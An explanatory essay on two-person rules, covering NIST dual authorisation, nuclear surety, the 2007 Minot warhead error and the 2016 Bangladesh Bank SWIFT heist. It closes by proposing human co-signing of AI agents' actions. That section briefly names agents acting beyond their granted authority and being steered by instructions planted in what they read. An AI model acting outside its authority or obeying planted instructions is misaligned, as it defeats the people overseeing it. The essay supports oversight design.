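# Two-person rules and what they offer for human sign-off on AI actions

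## What is a two-person rule, and what is it meant to stop?

Under a two-person rule, nobody may complete an action unless at least two authorised people take part. *Two-man rule*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2018), cites the Titan II, an American nuclear missile of the Cold War, as an example of such a rule built into hardware. Its crew could launch it only by turning two keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to work both. Armed forces also call it the two-man rule or the Two-Person Concept, while banks and public offices call it the four-eyes principle and computer security specialists call it dual authorisation. The initiator is the person who starts or proposes the action. A co-signer is someone else whose approval the action needs before it takes effect.

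The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a two-person rule for computer systems in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards also known as SP 800-53. Under control AC-3(2), which NIST calls dual authorisation or two-person control, the system executes a command only after two authorised individuals approve it. Each organisation chooses which commands the rule covers, and much of the rule's effect depends on that choice. The purpose, according to NIST, is to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST adds that organisations should consider rotating the duty to make collusion less likely, and should weigh the risk of delay where public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response.

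### Mistakes, insiders and stolen credentials

People adopt the rule to guard against three quite different dangers. The first is an honest mistake, such as a clerk typing an extra zero or an airman fetching the wrong missile. The second is an insider who means to abuse their authority. The third is an outsider who has obtained an authorized person's password, badge or key.

Nuclear planners drew part of this distinction early. An American weapon safety study held by the National Security Archive has separate headings for accidental human actions and deliberate unauthorised ones, alongside two kinds of equipment failure, and emphasises deliberate detonations. Current practice covers both human dangers with one rule. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction for every Air Force unit that works with nuclear weapons, includes a Two-Person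 Concept meant to prevent a lone person from doing anything incorrect or unauthorised to a weapon.

A design that deals well with one danger can be worthless against another. The distance between the Titan II switches defeats a crew member who has gone mad or taken a bribe. It does nothing about a mistake that both crew members share, since two people who believe the same false order will turn their keys together. (Shared belief is also how nuclear warheads came to leave Minot Air Force Base by accident in 2007.)

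Suppose a bank has a second clerk retype the amount of each payment without seeing the first entry. This catches most typing errors, because an error goes unnoticed only if both clerks make the same one. It doesn't catch a clerk who has forged the invoice, because the second clerk will copy the forged figure.

Giving the two clerks separate passwords stops either of them from both entering and approving a payment. But the computer checks only credentials, so an intruder who controls the bank's machines can collect both passwords and act as both clerks. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank in 2016 sent their orders under the bank's own credentials. Putting the second approval on a separate device would make the intruder's work harder, but it would not make the approver check payments more carefully.

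Even within NIST's catalogue, "dual authorisation" refers to two controls with different purposes. AC-3(2) guards against insiders, and its two approvers need only be authorised. A related control on changes to computer systems, reproduced on the web page *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two qualified people. They must have the skill to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and they are accountable for the result. An unskilled second person may deter an insider just by being present, but catching a mistake usually takes someone who knows the work.

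No version of the rule offers much protection against collusion, an open or tacit agreement between people who are meant to check each other. Protection against insiders depends on two authorised people being much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, gives this as a general principle, and it is plausible. NIST makes the limit explicit for separation of duties, the wider practice of dividing a task among several roles. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces NIST's wording, which is that the practice reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion".

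### The basic forms

Nuclear forces use joint presence. The US Air Force has its units mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. If one person in the zone had the chance to tamper with a weapon, the unit must report a violation, even if nobody touched anything. A team member may briefly go out of sight, or use a lavatory inside the zone, as long as nothing there gives access to the weapon. Joint presence covers the whole task, not only its last step, but it occupies two trained people for as long as the work lasts.

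Banks mostly use maker-checker, in which one employee enters a payment instruction and another approves it. The two do not have to meet. The checker spends seconds or minutes, while the nuclear team spends hours. However, the checker works from a record of the payment and has not watched anyone prepare it.

Under EU law, a named professional called the Qualified Person must certify each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. This person did not make the batch and could not have watched every step, so they rely on other people's records and tests. Their signature makes one person accountable for the whole batch.

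In an airline cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and the aircraft responds to the flying pilot without waiting for the other's consent. Strictly, this is not a two-person rule, because one person can complete the action. An error can go uncorrected if the monitoring pilot misses it or doesn't speak up or take over. Where a co-signature is compulsory, the action can't proceed until the second person signs. This difference matters a great deal when the second person is tired or shy.

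Holders of digital keys often use a quorum, or k-of-n, rule, under which any k of n authorised signers suffice. An attacker must obtain k keys, and the group can still sign after losing n − k, so with three of five a thief needs three keys and the group can lose two. The Titan II arrangement is two of two, so an attacker needs both people, but the absence of either one also stops a legitimate launch. Raising k makes theft harder but means that fewer lost keys can stop the group from signing. Adding signers while k stays fixed lets the group lose more keys, but makes theft easier because there are more people to rob or bribe. This protection depends on the keys belonging to different people, which the software generally cannot check.

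### What a second signature needs

Any of these forms can exist on paper without adding protection. A second signature adds protection only if the signer sees the real action, can judge it, is free to refuse, and does not depend on the initiator for any of this. The US Air Force instruction is useful because its terms can be read as ways to meet these conditions, written by people who expected someone to try to get around the rule.

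A two-person rule first requires that each person can see what the other is doing. The airmen who control entry to a no-lone zone work under the Two-Person Concept themselves, but they are not allowed to form a team with somebody inside. The instruction gives no reason, but it is probably that a guard at the door can see who goes in but not what they do there. An approver at a computer can be in the same position, because the screen shows a description of the payment rather than the payment the system will execute. If an intruder or a fault has made the two differ, the system makes a payment the approver didn't consent to.

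Each member of a nuclear team must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. An unqualified person may enter to do a specific job, but only when escorted by a full team, and does not count towards the two.

To be free to refuse, people need more than a reject option. Team members must act immediately to stop an unauthorised act and report deviations at once to a supervisor, which makes objecting part of the job. But a rule that lets either person stop a wrong action also lets either person stop a right one, so such rules carry exceptions. Anyone who wants to defeat the rule will look at these first. The Air Force permits deviation when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, and it states that war plan exercises do not count as emergencies. NIST describes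 an override for threats to human life or to critical operations, and the system must record the override for later audit.

Independence is the condition that is easiest to lose without noticing. Two signers are independent to the extent that one's mistake or corruption does not make the other's more likely. The chance that a wrong request gets past both is the chance that the first approves it, multiplied by the chance that the second approves it given that the first already has. Suppose each person working alone would miss one wrong request in ten. If the two are independent, one in a hundred gets past both. If the second approves half of what the first has missed, one in twenty does. If the second always trusts the first, one in ten does, and the second signer adds no protection.

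### Where the rule came from

The idea is much older than the missiles. In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, chief minister to Henry VIII, ordered every English parish to keep its register of weddings, christenings and burials in a coffer with two locks. The parson held one key and the churchwardens the other, so neither could open the coffer and alter the register alone.

American forces adopted two-person control of nuclear weapons around 1960. Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* reprints the recollection of a former analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, that until 1957 the weapons had no safety locks and one man alone could have set one off. The recollection was written down long afterwards, but the worry is well documented. In October 1958 Fred Iklé of RAND wrote a memorandum on accidental and unauthorised detonation, which Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental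 or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, describes as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. The remedies Wellerstein picks out are technical: locks on the weapons, and sensors that keep a warhead from firing unless conditions match an authorised use. This evidence doesn't show that Iklé invented the two-person rule, though he was working on the danger it addresses. One early lock combined a technical safeguard with two-person control by splitting a four-digit code between two custodians, so that each knew only two digits.

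The Air Force was building up its safety reviews in the same years. According to a history of weapon safety that the National Security Archive (2022) posted, an Air Force group was studying the safety of nuclear weapon systems in 1957 and 1958, and such studies had become a standing process by 1960. The two-person rule's own early history is harder to find, and Wellerstein's entry on the rule lists it among the parts still to be added.

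The four-eyes principle entered German banking law after the Cologne private bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974 following heavy currency speculation. In May 1975 the federal government sent parliament a bill to restore public confidence in the banks, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über das Kreditwesen* (1975). Its measures included a "Vieraugenprinzip", or four-eyes principle. The bill puts the word in quotation marks, which suggests that it was already in use. Krimphove (2015), in *Banken- und Wirtschaftskrisen als „Motor“ der Entwicklung des Bank- und Kapitalmarktrechts*, dates the resulting amendment to 24 March 1976.

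That bill required a bank to have at least two managers who were not merely honorary, and the supervisor had to refuse a licence to a bank with fewer. This differs from what most people now mean by four eyes, since the bill did not require a second signature on a payment. The government gave two reasons for the rule, and they require different things of the managers. The first was that when a sole manager falls ill or goes on holiday, nobody competent is in charge. Either manager can fill that gap alone. The second was that crimes at banks with one manager would probably not have happened if two had run the bank. Preventing such crimes requires each manager to be able to check the other.

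The bill did affect some individual decisions. Large loans already needed the unanimous consent of all managers, but this provided no second check in a bank with only one manager. Banks had not told supervisors about loans that one manager granted alone and the others approved afterwards, and the bill required them to report these within a month.

The rule also concerns judgement and independence. Cooperative banks often had unpaid board members without banking experience, and the government said they did not satisfy the principle. The 14 remaining bankers who traded as sole proprietors could continue without a second manager, because a sole owner has practically no way to appoint one of equal rank. Banks with only one manager and total assets of up to ten million marks got five years to comply instead of one, because they could not immediately afford a second salary.

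### Why the question now arises for AI

All these rules assume that the initiator is a person. Software agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, now start payments, deploy new code and place orders. Many people propose requiring humans to co-sign the most serious of these actions before they take effect. The three dangers remain, in altered form. An agent can make a mistake, it can act outside the authority its owner gave it, and an outsider can steer it without stealing a password, by planting instructions in the material it reads. The co-signer may know only what the agent wrote about the action in its request.

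## How does the rule guard nuclear weapons, and why did it fail at Minot in 2007?

Under the US Air Force's 2013 instruction, the Two-Person Concept was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act on a nuclear weapon. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which replaced that instruction, changed the aim to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. (Surety is the military's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control.) The newer aim is easier to meet, since no unit can promise that a lone person will never get near a weapon.

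Each member of a team must know the task well enough to spot a wrong act. Each also needs the commander's authorisation, certification under a screening programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, safety training and an assignment to the task. The team must enforce the rule until other authorised people relieve it or it has secured the weapon. A service member who neglects the duty to stop and report wrong acts breaks military law.

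The emergency exception is narrow, and a unit that uses it must report doing so to the base's weapons safety office. A weapon system's safety rules can also allow exceptions. Single-seat fighters have no room for a second person, so the Air Force relies on screening instead. A pilot with only interim certification may not fly a single-seat fighter that carries nuclear weapons.

Locks and seals extend the rule to times when no team is present. A unit may store a "critical component", such as the code device of a land-based missile, in a vault with two padlocks, provided that no one person can open both. Detectors on the doors and inside the room must report to a staffed post elsewhere. During maintenance at a missile launch centre, after the crew has removed the critical components, one qualified person may watch the lift-room door alone, as long as the combinations of its two locks are split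 between that person and the maintenance team. The team must also put a numbered seal on the door and confirm the number with someone off the site, for example at a second launch centre, so that the check includes a witness whom nobody at the door can pressure or distract.

### Launch keys and the president

The same principle applies to launching the Minuteman III, the land-based missile the United States now deploys. Two officers staff each underground launch centre. Launch orders arrive as coded messages, and both officers must check them against codes the crew keeps in a safe with two locks, one for each officer. If both agree the order is genuine, they turn two separated keys at the same time, as a Titan II crew did.

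One crew's key turn counts as a single vote, and the missiles normally need votes from two centres to launch. According to published descriptions, a lone vote takes effect only after a delay, during which the other centres in the squadron can cancel it. The delay gives honest crews time to stop a rogue one, but still lets a single surviving centre launch after an attack has destroyed the rest.

Crews in separate centres are harder to corrupt together than two officers who share a room, because a conspirator would have to win over people at another site who can't see or hear him. Separate centres don't give the same protection against a false order that looks genuine. Every crew checks the order in the same way, so an order that deceived the first crew would probably deceive the others.

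The crews check whether an order is authentic but do not judge whether it is wise. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the potential use of nuclear weapons "rests solely with the President", so the decision has no co-signer. Consistent with this, the safety standards that the U.S. Air Force applies call for measures to prevent deliberate launches except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority. For the purposes of safety design, they also require engineers to treat targeting data that arrives through national command channels as valid on receipt. The two-person rule therefore binds everyone who handles or launches the weapons, but not the President, who orders their use.

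### The wrong pylon

In the summer of 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers then flew the inert missiles south. Each bomber carried six missiles under each wing, on a rack called a pylon. Armed and inert missiles look the same from the outside, so to tell them apart someone has to shine a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and read the label inside.

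On 30 August 2007, one of the two pylons under a B-52 still had its six warheads. The head of Air Combat Command told Major General Raaberg to investigate, and his *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007) reconstructs how the warheads were moved from interviews with more than seventy witnesses. The Pentagon also asked its outside advisers, the Defense Science Board, for a study. Their *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) concentrates on systemic causes.

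The error began when the munitions squadron at Minot decided to replace one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. The Defense Science Board found that the squadron put the change in the movement plan but not in the documents that crews used for their daily work, which still listed the original pair. As a result, technicians removed the warheads from the replacement, while the handling crews prepared to fetch the original pylon.

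Accounts differ on which document was wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) says the squadron noted the swap on informal slides but did not update the official schedule. Raaberg writes in one place that the printed schedule listed the armed pylon, and in another that it listed the replacement. But he is clear that hardly anyone consulted it. Supervisors came to meetings with blank notebooks and worked from slides that a very junior airman had prepared.

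On the morning of 29 August, a handling team opened the shelter at 8:49 and had the armed pylon outside by 9:12. The first people in should have checked every missile on all five pylons in the shelter, but Raaberg concluded that the team had not had time to do so. One man testified that he saw nobody with a flashlight or a checklist at the armed pylon, so he asked whether it was "good to go", and a colleague said it was. Another, who was supposed to do part of the check, testified that nobody had asked him to and that he had never done one before. The inert pylon from a neighbouring shelter had paper signs marking it as a ferry load, while the armed one had none. Security cameras recorded the difference, but nobody remarked on it.

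While the team was at the shelters, the woman who ran the maintenance bay warned the assistant head of the weapons-handling section that this pylon had never been through her shop and was not ready. He checked a schedule on the computer and didn't find the pylon, which supported her. He phoned the team's chief at the shelter, who told him he was looking at the wrong schedule. After checking another schedule and some notes on a whiteboard, he decided the chief was right and never called her back. Raaberg, who interviewed her, had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if he had called back.

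At 9:25 the munitions control centre gave permission to tow both pylons to the aircraft. The controller had access to a tracking program that still listed warheads in all six missiles on the armed pylon, but he didn't open it. At the aircraft, the crew chief, who is responsible for the plane on the ground, should have verified the payloads before accepting them. A separate crew then spent most of the day attaching the pylons. It confirmed that each missile was in its safe setting, but its manual did not require it to check the payload.

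The flight crew arrived the next morning. Its radar navigator was required to check all twelve missiles but looked at only one, on the right-hand pylon, which happened to be the inert pylon. He told investigators that he had been trained to do only a spot check, and some in his squadron agreed that this had become the custom. The bomber took off at 8:40. According to Raaberg, the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles but could have dropped them in an emergency.

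The plane landed at Barksdale at 11:23 a.m., and a munitions crew came to unload it that evening. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the crew expected a routine job, but one airman saw something wrong and called a supervisor, who shone a flashlight through the window and found a live warhead. U.S. Air Force briefing slides give the time of discovery as 8:37 p.m. The warheads had gone unrecognised for just under 36 hours, since the team at Minot opened the shelter at 8:49 a.m. the previous day.

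### Four missed checks or five breakdowns

The Defense Science Board counts four groups that failed to verify the payload, while the Air Force told the press of five procedural breakdowns. The two counts cover the same events but include different things. Arms Control Wonk's *An "Isolated Incident"* (2007) reproduces part of a one-page Air Force paper listing the five breakdowns, and Air & Space Forces Magazine describes all five.

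| Stage | What went wrong | Defense Science Board: four groups | Air Force: five breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the shelter | Breakout crew did not check every missile | Yes | Yes |
| Hitching the trailer | Convoy crew began before the check was over | No | Yes |
| Before towing | Convoy crew did not check the payload itself | Yes | Yes |
| Permission to tow | Controller did not consult the database | No | Yes |
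| Handover at the aircraft | Crew chief did not verify the payload | Yes | No |
| Before take-off | Navigator looked at one missile of twelve | Yes | Yes |

The Board counted the four groups that took charge of the missiles in turn and should have looked at them. It therefore left out the controller, who worked at a desk, and the early hitching, which was an error of timing. The Air Force's list omits the crew chief. Together, the two lists include five separate checks that could have found the warheads, and the early hitching made the first one easier to skip.

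### How the procedure wore down

At the Pentagon briefing in October 2007, the Air Force general who presented the findings called the event isolated and said that a limited number of airmen had failed to follow sound procedures (Newton, 2007, *U.S. DOD Briefing on B-52 Munitions and the 'Bent Spear' Incident*). But the Defense Science Board concluded that the problems had developed over more than a decade. The Board's conclusion fits the facts better, because the handlers at Minot and the navigator from Barksdale belonged to different wings and had different bosses, yet both had replaced a full check with a quicker one.

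The check at the shelter should take about 45 minutes, and nothing else should happen in the shelter until it is over. To save time, crews had got into the habit of hitching the trailer during the check. Some witnesses told Raaberg that when the two jobs overlapped, drivers also skipped their own inspection of the payload, as long as they confirmed that somebody else had looked. If that person hadn't looked, the driver could be told that the payload had been inspected when nobody had checked it.

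Crews had also cut back the warning signs. They had once put placards on several sides of an inert pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 crews at Minot used only a sheet of printer paper. The Defense Science Board could find no written directive describing what the markings should be, so nobody had to approve the change. The system also marked the harmless pylons rather than the dangerous ones, a weakness that larger signs would not have fixed. The only warning on a dangerous pylon was a missing sheet of paper, and people are much less likely to notice something missing than something in front of them.

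The Air Force once required people to check serial numbers and sign a formal document each time bomber weapons passed from the breakout crew to the convoy crew, then to the crew chief and finally to the aircrew. It dropped this requirement for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of intercontinental missiles, explaining that those warheads regularly leave the base, whereas bomber weapons move only within it, for exercises. But the bomber missiles on the ferry flights to Barksdale were leaving the base under the looser rules. Each crew would have found the mistake if it had compared the serial numbers on the missiles with the build-up sheet, which records the missiles and warheads on each pylon.

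The checklists required both the breakout crew and the aircrew to "verify which payload is installed", but some of the people the Defense Science Board interviewed did not take "verify" to mean a physical check. On that reading, someone who had seen the schedule had already verified the payload. The directives gave no basis for a lighter check on missiles that people believed to be inert, because the same checklist covered live, test, training and ferry payloads.

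Inspectors missed all of this. Minot had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996, with one failure in 2003 over loading a missile, and had earned high ratings in four exercises that tested its readiness for war. Raaberg reviewed the reports and found no sign of a general decline. One reason is that the readiness inspections required little. According to the Defense Science Board, a wing might have to prepare as few as one aircraft. Another reason is that units knew when the inspectors were coming. Raaberg describes bases training an "A Team" to meet the inspectors and keeping the "B Team" out of sight. The one useful warning came from an unannounced check in June 2007, when evaluators at Minot failed a two-man crew on the procedure for entering a shelter and checking missiles. The sergeant on that crew held the same role when the armed pylon left its shelter in August.

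The work had also come to seem less serious. B-52 crews and weapons handlers told the Defense Science Board that they spent between 5 and 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission, and most of those who handled the bomber weapons had never served on nuclear alert. Moving the weapons had become something they did for practice. At Barksdale, one airman described the ferry flights to Raaberg as just carrying "carcasses" from one place to another. (Repeating a check that always passes also dulls attention in itself, and psychologists have measured how much.)

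### Two people who believe the same thing

The two-person rule exists to stop a person acting alone, and the people who moved the pylon at Minot did not work alone. A handling team had six positions, including a sentry and someone who controlled entry to the shelter. The Air Force had screened these people for reliability, and nobody has suggested that any of them meant harm. But they all believed that the missiles were inert, and their checks were not independent because that belief came directly or indirectly from the same schedule.

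This is why the number of checks was so misleading. As an invented example, suppose that crews who look through the window always read the label correctly, and that one crew in ten skips the look, independently of the others. Four crews in a row will then all miss an armed pylon once in 10,000 times. But if nine crews in ten skip the look whenever the schedule lists the missiles as inert, all four will miss the warheads about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A fifth crew with the same habit lowers this only to 59%, so adding a check does little when people skip every check for the same reason.

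Two sources of information that morning did not depend on the schedule. One was the tracking database, which nobody opened. The other was the head of the maintenance bay, who knew which pylons her shop had worked on. The man she warned tried to settle the matter, but he checked what she said against more schedules and a whiteboard whose notes came from the same faulty slides. He would have learned more by having someone inspect the pylons with a flashlight.

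The false belief also disabled protections that depend on knowing a weapon is present. According to a *Washington Post* account carried by the Sun Journal, the warheads hung on the aircraft without special guard for more than 15 hours at Minot and nearly nine more at Barksdale. Newton maintained that they never left the custody of airmen and were never unsecured. Both statements may be true, since the aircraft stood on a guarded base. But a crew would not set up a no-lone zone around a bomber it thought was carrying dummy warheads, so it is hard to be sure that the rule held overnight, even though several people were always at work while the missiles were moving.

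The same belief weakened the last check before take-off. Air Combat Command had asked for nuclear-qualified crews on these flights, but the squadron at Barksdale treated the job as ordinary transport. It sent the smallest crew the aircraft's manual allowed, so two weapons-qualified navigators could not inspect the missiles together.

The crew that unloaded the plane also expected inert missiles and had no better paperwork, but it did the check anyway. A check helps with this kind of error only if people do it the same way whatever they expect to find.

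### What the Air Force changed

In its initial response, the U.S. Air Force counted its entire nuclear stockpile, found no other discrepancies, suspended the ferry flights and ordered a one-day stand-down for units to review their procedures. It also barred the bomb wing at Minot from handling the type of weapon involved. It removed three senior commanders, two at Minot and one at Barksdale (Baker, 2007, *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*). More than 90 people lost their clearance for nuclear duties while investigators worked out what each had done. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked for the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, citing Minot and a separate case in which missile parts had gone to Taiwan by mistake.

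The proposals for changing the procedure differ in how well they deal with a false belief that everyone involved shares. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back the signed transfer of custody, with serial numbers, for every nuclear-capable cruise missile that leaves the storage area. This works only if the signer reads the number off the missile instead of copying it from the previous sheet. The Board also wanted the wing commander to approve each such movement, which adds a senior signature but not necessarily new information about the missiles. Its proposal to store nuclear weapons apart from inert ones is stronger, because a crew sent to a building with no warheads can't bring one out by mistake.

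Raaberg proposed a radiation check on any missile leaving the storage area. The reading would not depend on the schedule, so it would have exposed the error at Minot even if everyone on the team was convinced that the missiles were inert. He also wanted two weapons-qualified people to inspect every missile before flight, whatever its supposed payload. His other proposals were a single schedule that only a few people could change and unannounced nuclear inspections.

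The largest change was organisational. A task force under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, recommended in September 2008 that one major command take charge of all the Air Force's nuclear forces. Air Force Global Strike Command began work in August 2009 and took over both the missiles and the nuclear bombers. This addressed the neglect that the Defense Science Board had described, though a new command does not by itself ensure that airmen inspect the missiles they handle.

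There is little evidence that the improvements lasted. A year after the flight, the U.S. Department of Defense published the Schlesinger report, which found that inspections still varied between commands and that inspectors lacked proper training. The Air Force was then tracking more than 180 corrective actions. Ten years after the flight, Air & Space Forces Magazine credited the incident with wide-ranging improvements, but the generals it quoted about far closer scrutiny were describing forces they had commanded. The Defense Science Board had noted that official reviews in 1995, 1998 and 2006 gave similar warnings and that leaders appeared to receive them well, but that very few of the recommendations had a lasting effect. In 2014, with the new command in place, the Air Force discovered that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their proficiency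 exams.

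## How do banks split a payment between people, and how was the split beaten at Bangladesh Bank?

Anyone with a flashlight could have found the warheads at Minot by looking at the missiles. A bank clerk approving a payment has no physical object to inspect, because the payment exists only as a computer record. A bank that splits the work between several people therefore has to consider whether they are all relying on the same wrong record and who is really using the computer.

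### One payment in five steps

Suppose an importer asks its bank to send $4 million to a supplier abroad. The maker-checker rule requires two employees to handle the payment, and many banks add a third for one this large. The table shows a typical arrangement, though banks divide the work differently and use fewer steps for small sums.

| Step | Who does it | What they can see | What it guards against |
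|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A payments clerk (the maker) | The customer's instruction and a blank form | An outsider posing as the customer, if the clerk phones the customer back |
| Verification | A second clerk (the checker) | The stored payment, often with the amount hidden until the clerk retypes it | Typing errors |
| Authorisation | A more senior employee | A summary of the payment and the supporting papers | An insider who invents or alters a payment |
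| Release | The bank's payment software | The approvals on record and the format of the message | A message leaving without approval |
| Reconciliation, the next day | Someone outside the payments team | The bank's own records and a statement from the bank that paid | Anything the earlier steps missed |

The importer's bank releases the payment order to SWIFT, a network that carries messages between banks but moves no money itself. SWIFT has 11,000 member institutions (Kabir, 2023, *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*). The order goes to another bank, where the importer's bank holds an account. The receiving bank checks that the message is authentic and then pays, but it cannot tell who was at the sending bank's keyboard.

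Reconciliation is the only one of these steps that uses another bank's records. The other bank's statement lists what it paid, so a clerk who compares the two sets of records will find a payment that the importer's bank never meant to make. By then the money has left, and getting it back depends on how quickly people at other banks respond.

Nothing in the first four steps establishes that two human beings took part. The payment software refuses to let one user account both enter and approve a payment, but this doesn't stop a clerk who borrows a colleague's password, an administrator who can create a second account, or two insiders who agree to cheat, as investigators alleged at Punjab National Bank in India. (Some banks also impose compulsory leave, so that a stand-in sees each employee's work.)

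### A theft under valid credentials

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, holds dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In February 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system to order payments of about $951 million from that account. The most detailed official description of how they got in is a 2018 US Department of Justice criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer. An FBI agent wrote it, relying on forensic examination of Bangladesh Bank's computers, and no trial has tested it.

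On 29 January 2015 the thieves emailed sixteen addresses at the bank, posing as a job applicant and linking to a supposed résumé. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file over the next four weeks, and by March the thieves had a hidden way back into the network. In May somebody used invented names to open the accounts in the Philippines that later received the stolen money. The thieves waited until January 2016 to move against the payment system.

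A barrier between the bank's ordinary computers and its payment machines should have stopped the intruders at that point. Kabir reports that the bank had four computers and four servers connected to SWIFT, that these machines also had access to the open internet, and that nobody monitored them. He also says the network had no firewall, but the FBI agent mentions one whose settings the intruders changed on 20 January 2016, so Kabir probably means that no firewall separated the SWIFT machines from everything else.

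On 29 January 2016 the intruders moved through the network to the server that ran the bank's SWIFT software. They tried to log in at least four times, once under the name of a South American currency exchange they were also targeting, apparently because they had mixed up their victims. Bangladesh Bank had no account of that name, so anyone reviewing failed log-ins would have had several days' warning.

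Next the thieves had to get past maker-checker. According to Kabir, they got passwords by recording what employees typed. The FBI agent writes that access to the SWIFT computers let them impersonate employees with authority to create and send messages. Neither says how many accounts the thieves used at Bangladesh Bank, or whether they took separate logins for the person who enters a payment and the person who approves it. This probably made little difference, because the software checked credentials and had no way to verify that different people were using them. Requiring a third or fourth approver on the same machines would only have delayed the thieves a little while they captured another password.

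Bangladesh Bank says in its lawsuit that the thieves logged in at about 8:36 p.m. on Thursday 4 February and sent 36 orders between 8:55 and 10:30, roughly one every three minutes (quoted by a New York trial court in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2023). Other accounts, including Kabir's, give 35 orders. It was morning in New York, where the Fed's staff were at work, but in Bangladesh the weekend begins on Friday.

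The forged orders should still have left records for staff to find. The bank's SWIFT software printed each message or saved it to a file, and recorded the details in a database. The thieves installed malware that deleted the records of these orders, and the printer stopped. The security company BAE Systems found what it believed were the thieves' tools in an online malware collection, where somebody in Bangladesh had submitted them. BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) concludes that the tools would have covered the thieves' tracks, giving them more time to launder the money.

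This defeated reconciliation as long as the bank's staff relied on their own records. Messages from the Fed could have exposed the theft, but they were of little use as an independent check because they came in through the same SWIFT system, which the thieves controlled.

The thieves had programmed part of the malware to erase itself at 6 a.m. on 6 February. Staff had shut the server down the day before, so the instruction failed when they restarted it, and investigators recovered the program.

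### Who stopped the other payments

The New York Fed at first rejected all 35 orders because they were wrongly formatted, according to *NY Fed rejected cyber-heist transfer before moving $111m*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. (The headline sum is in Australian dollars.) The Fed later paid five resubmitted orders worth US$101 million. A formatting rejection goes back to whoever sent the order, which is sensible when the sender is an honest clerk, but here it gave the thieves a chance to correct the orders.

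Richard Dzina, an executive at the New York Fed, said that its staff "acted properly" because the thieves had valid credentials (Fortune, 2016). He was right in the narrow sense that the messages did come from Bangladesh Bank's system. A later Fortune (2016) report adds that the Fed checked such requests chiefly for money laundering and for people under US sanctions. Those checks were not meant to catch a forged order that named nobody on a sanctions list.

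Luck seems to have played a large part in stopping the other thirty orders, worth about $850 million. Many of them named a bank branch in the Philippines whose address included the word "Jupiter". According to people familiar with the incident cited in BusinessLIVE's *How New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber heist* (2016), a shipping company and a tanker that the United States had sanctioned over Iran shared that name, and the match made the Fed look harder at the orders. Even so, the four payments to the Philippines that the Fed did release went to accounts at the same branch.

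The fifth payment, of $20 million, was for a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka. The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that the thieves misspelled the word as "fundation", and that this led Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, and a Sri Lankan bank to query it with Bangladesh Bank. Kabir says the Sri Lankan bank first became suspicious because the sum was so large for the country. The FBI agent credits the receiving bank alone. In all three accounts, the money never reached the thieves. Whoever noticed first was checking whether the payment made sense, which the credentials could not show.

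That left four payments of $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million, totalling $81 million. The Fed's staff had tried to contact Bangladesh Bank, but it was the weekend there. When Bangladesh Bank discovered the problem and wrote to New York, it was the weekend in the United States. On Monday 8 February the Philippines had a public holiday.

Bangladesh Bank blames Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that held the accounts, for much of what followed. It alleges that RCBC's senior managers lifted a freeze on the accounts on Friday evening, about 45 minutes after it began. It also alleges that somebody signed RCBC out of SWIFT on Sunday morning, so the requests to stop payment went unread until Tuesday, and that RCBC then let about $58.2 million leave the accounts before freezing them again that afternoon. RCBC denies that it was part of a conspiracy.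 If the first allegation is true, keeping the original freeze in place would have protected the money still in the accounts on Tuesday morning, even with the requests unread.

### Recovery and lawsuits up to 2026

Bangladesh has recovered only a small part of the $81 million. According to a Bengali-language report by bdnews24.com (2026), the Philippine government handed over $15 million that it had recovered from a casino owner, and $66.4 million is still missing. Kabir puts the recovered sum at about $18 million. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC nearly $53 million.

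People also disagreed about who was responsible for the breach. Kabir writes that investigators found five Bangladesh Bank officials negligent. Bangladeshi police suspected that the recent connection of a new settlement system to SWIFT had given the thieves a way in. The former governor who led the bank's internal inquiry spoke of "extreme carelessness" and said that SWIFT should review its technology.

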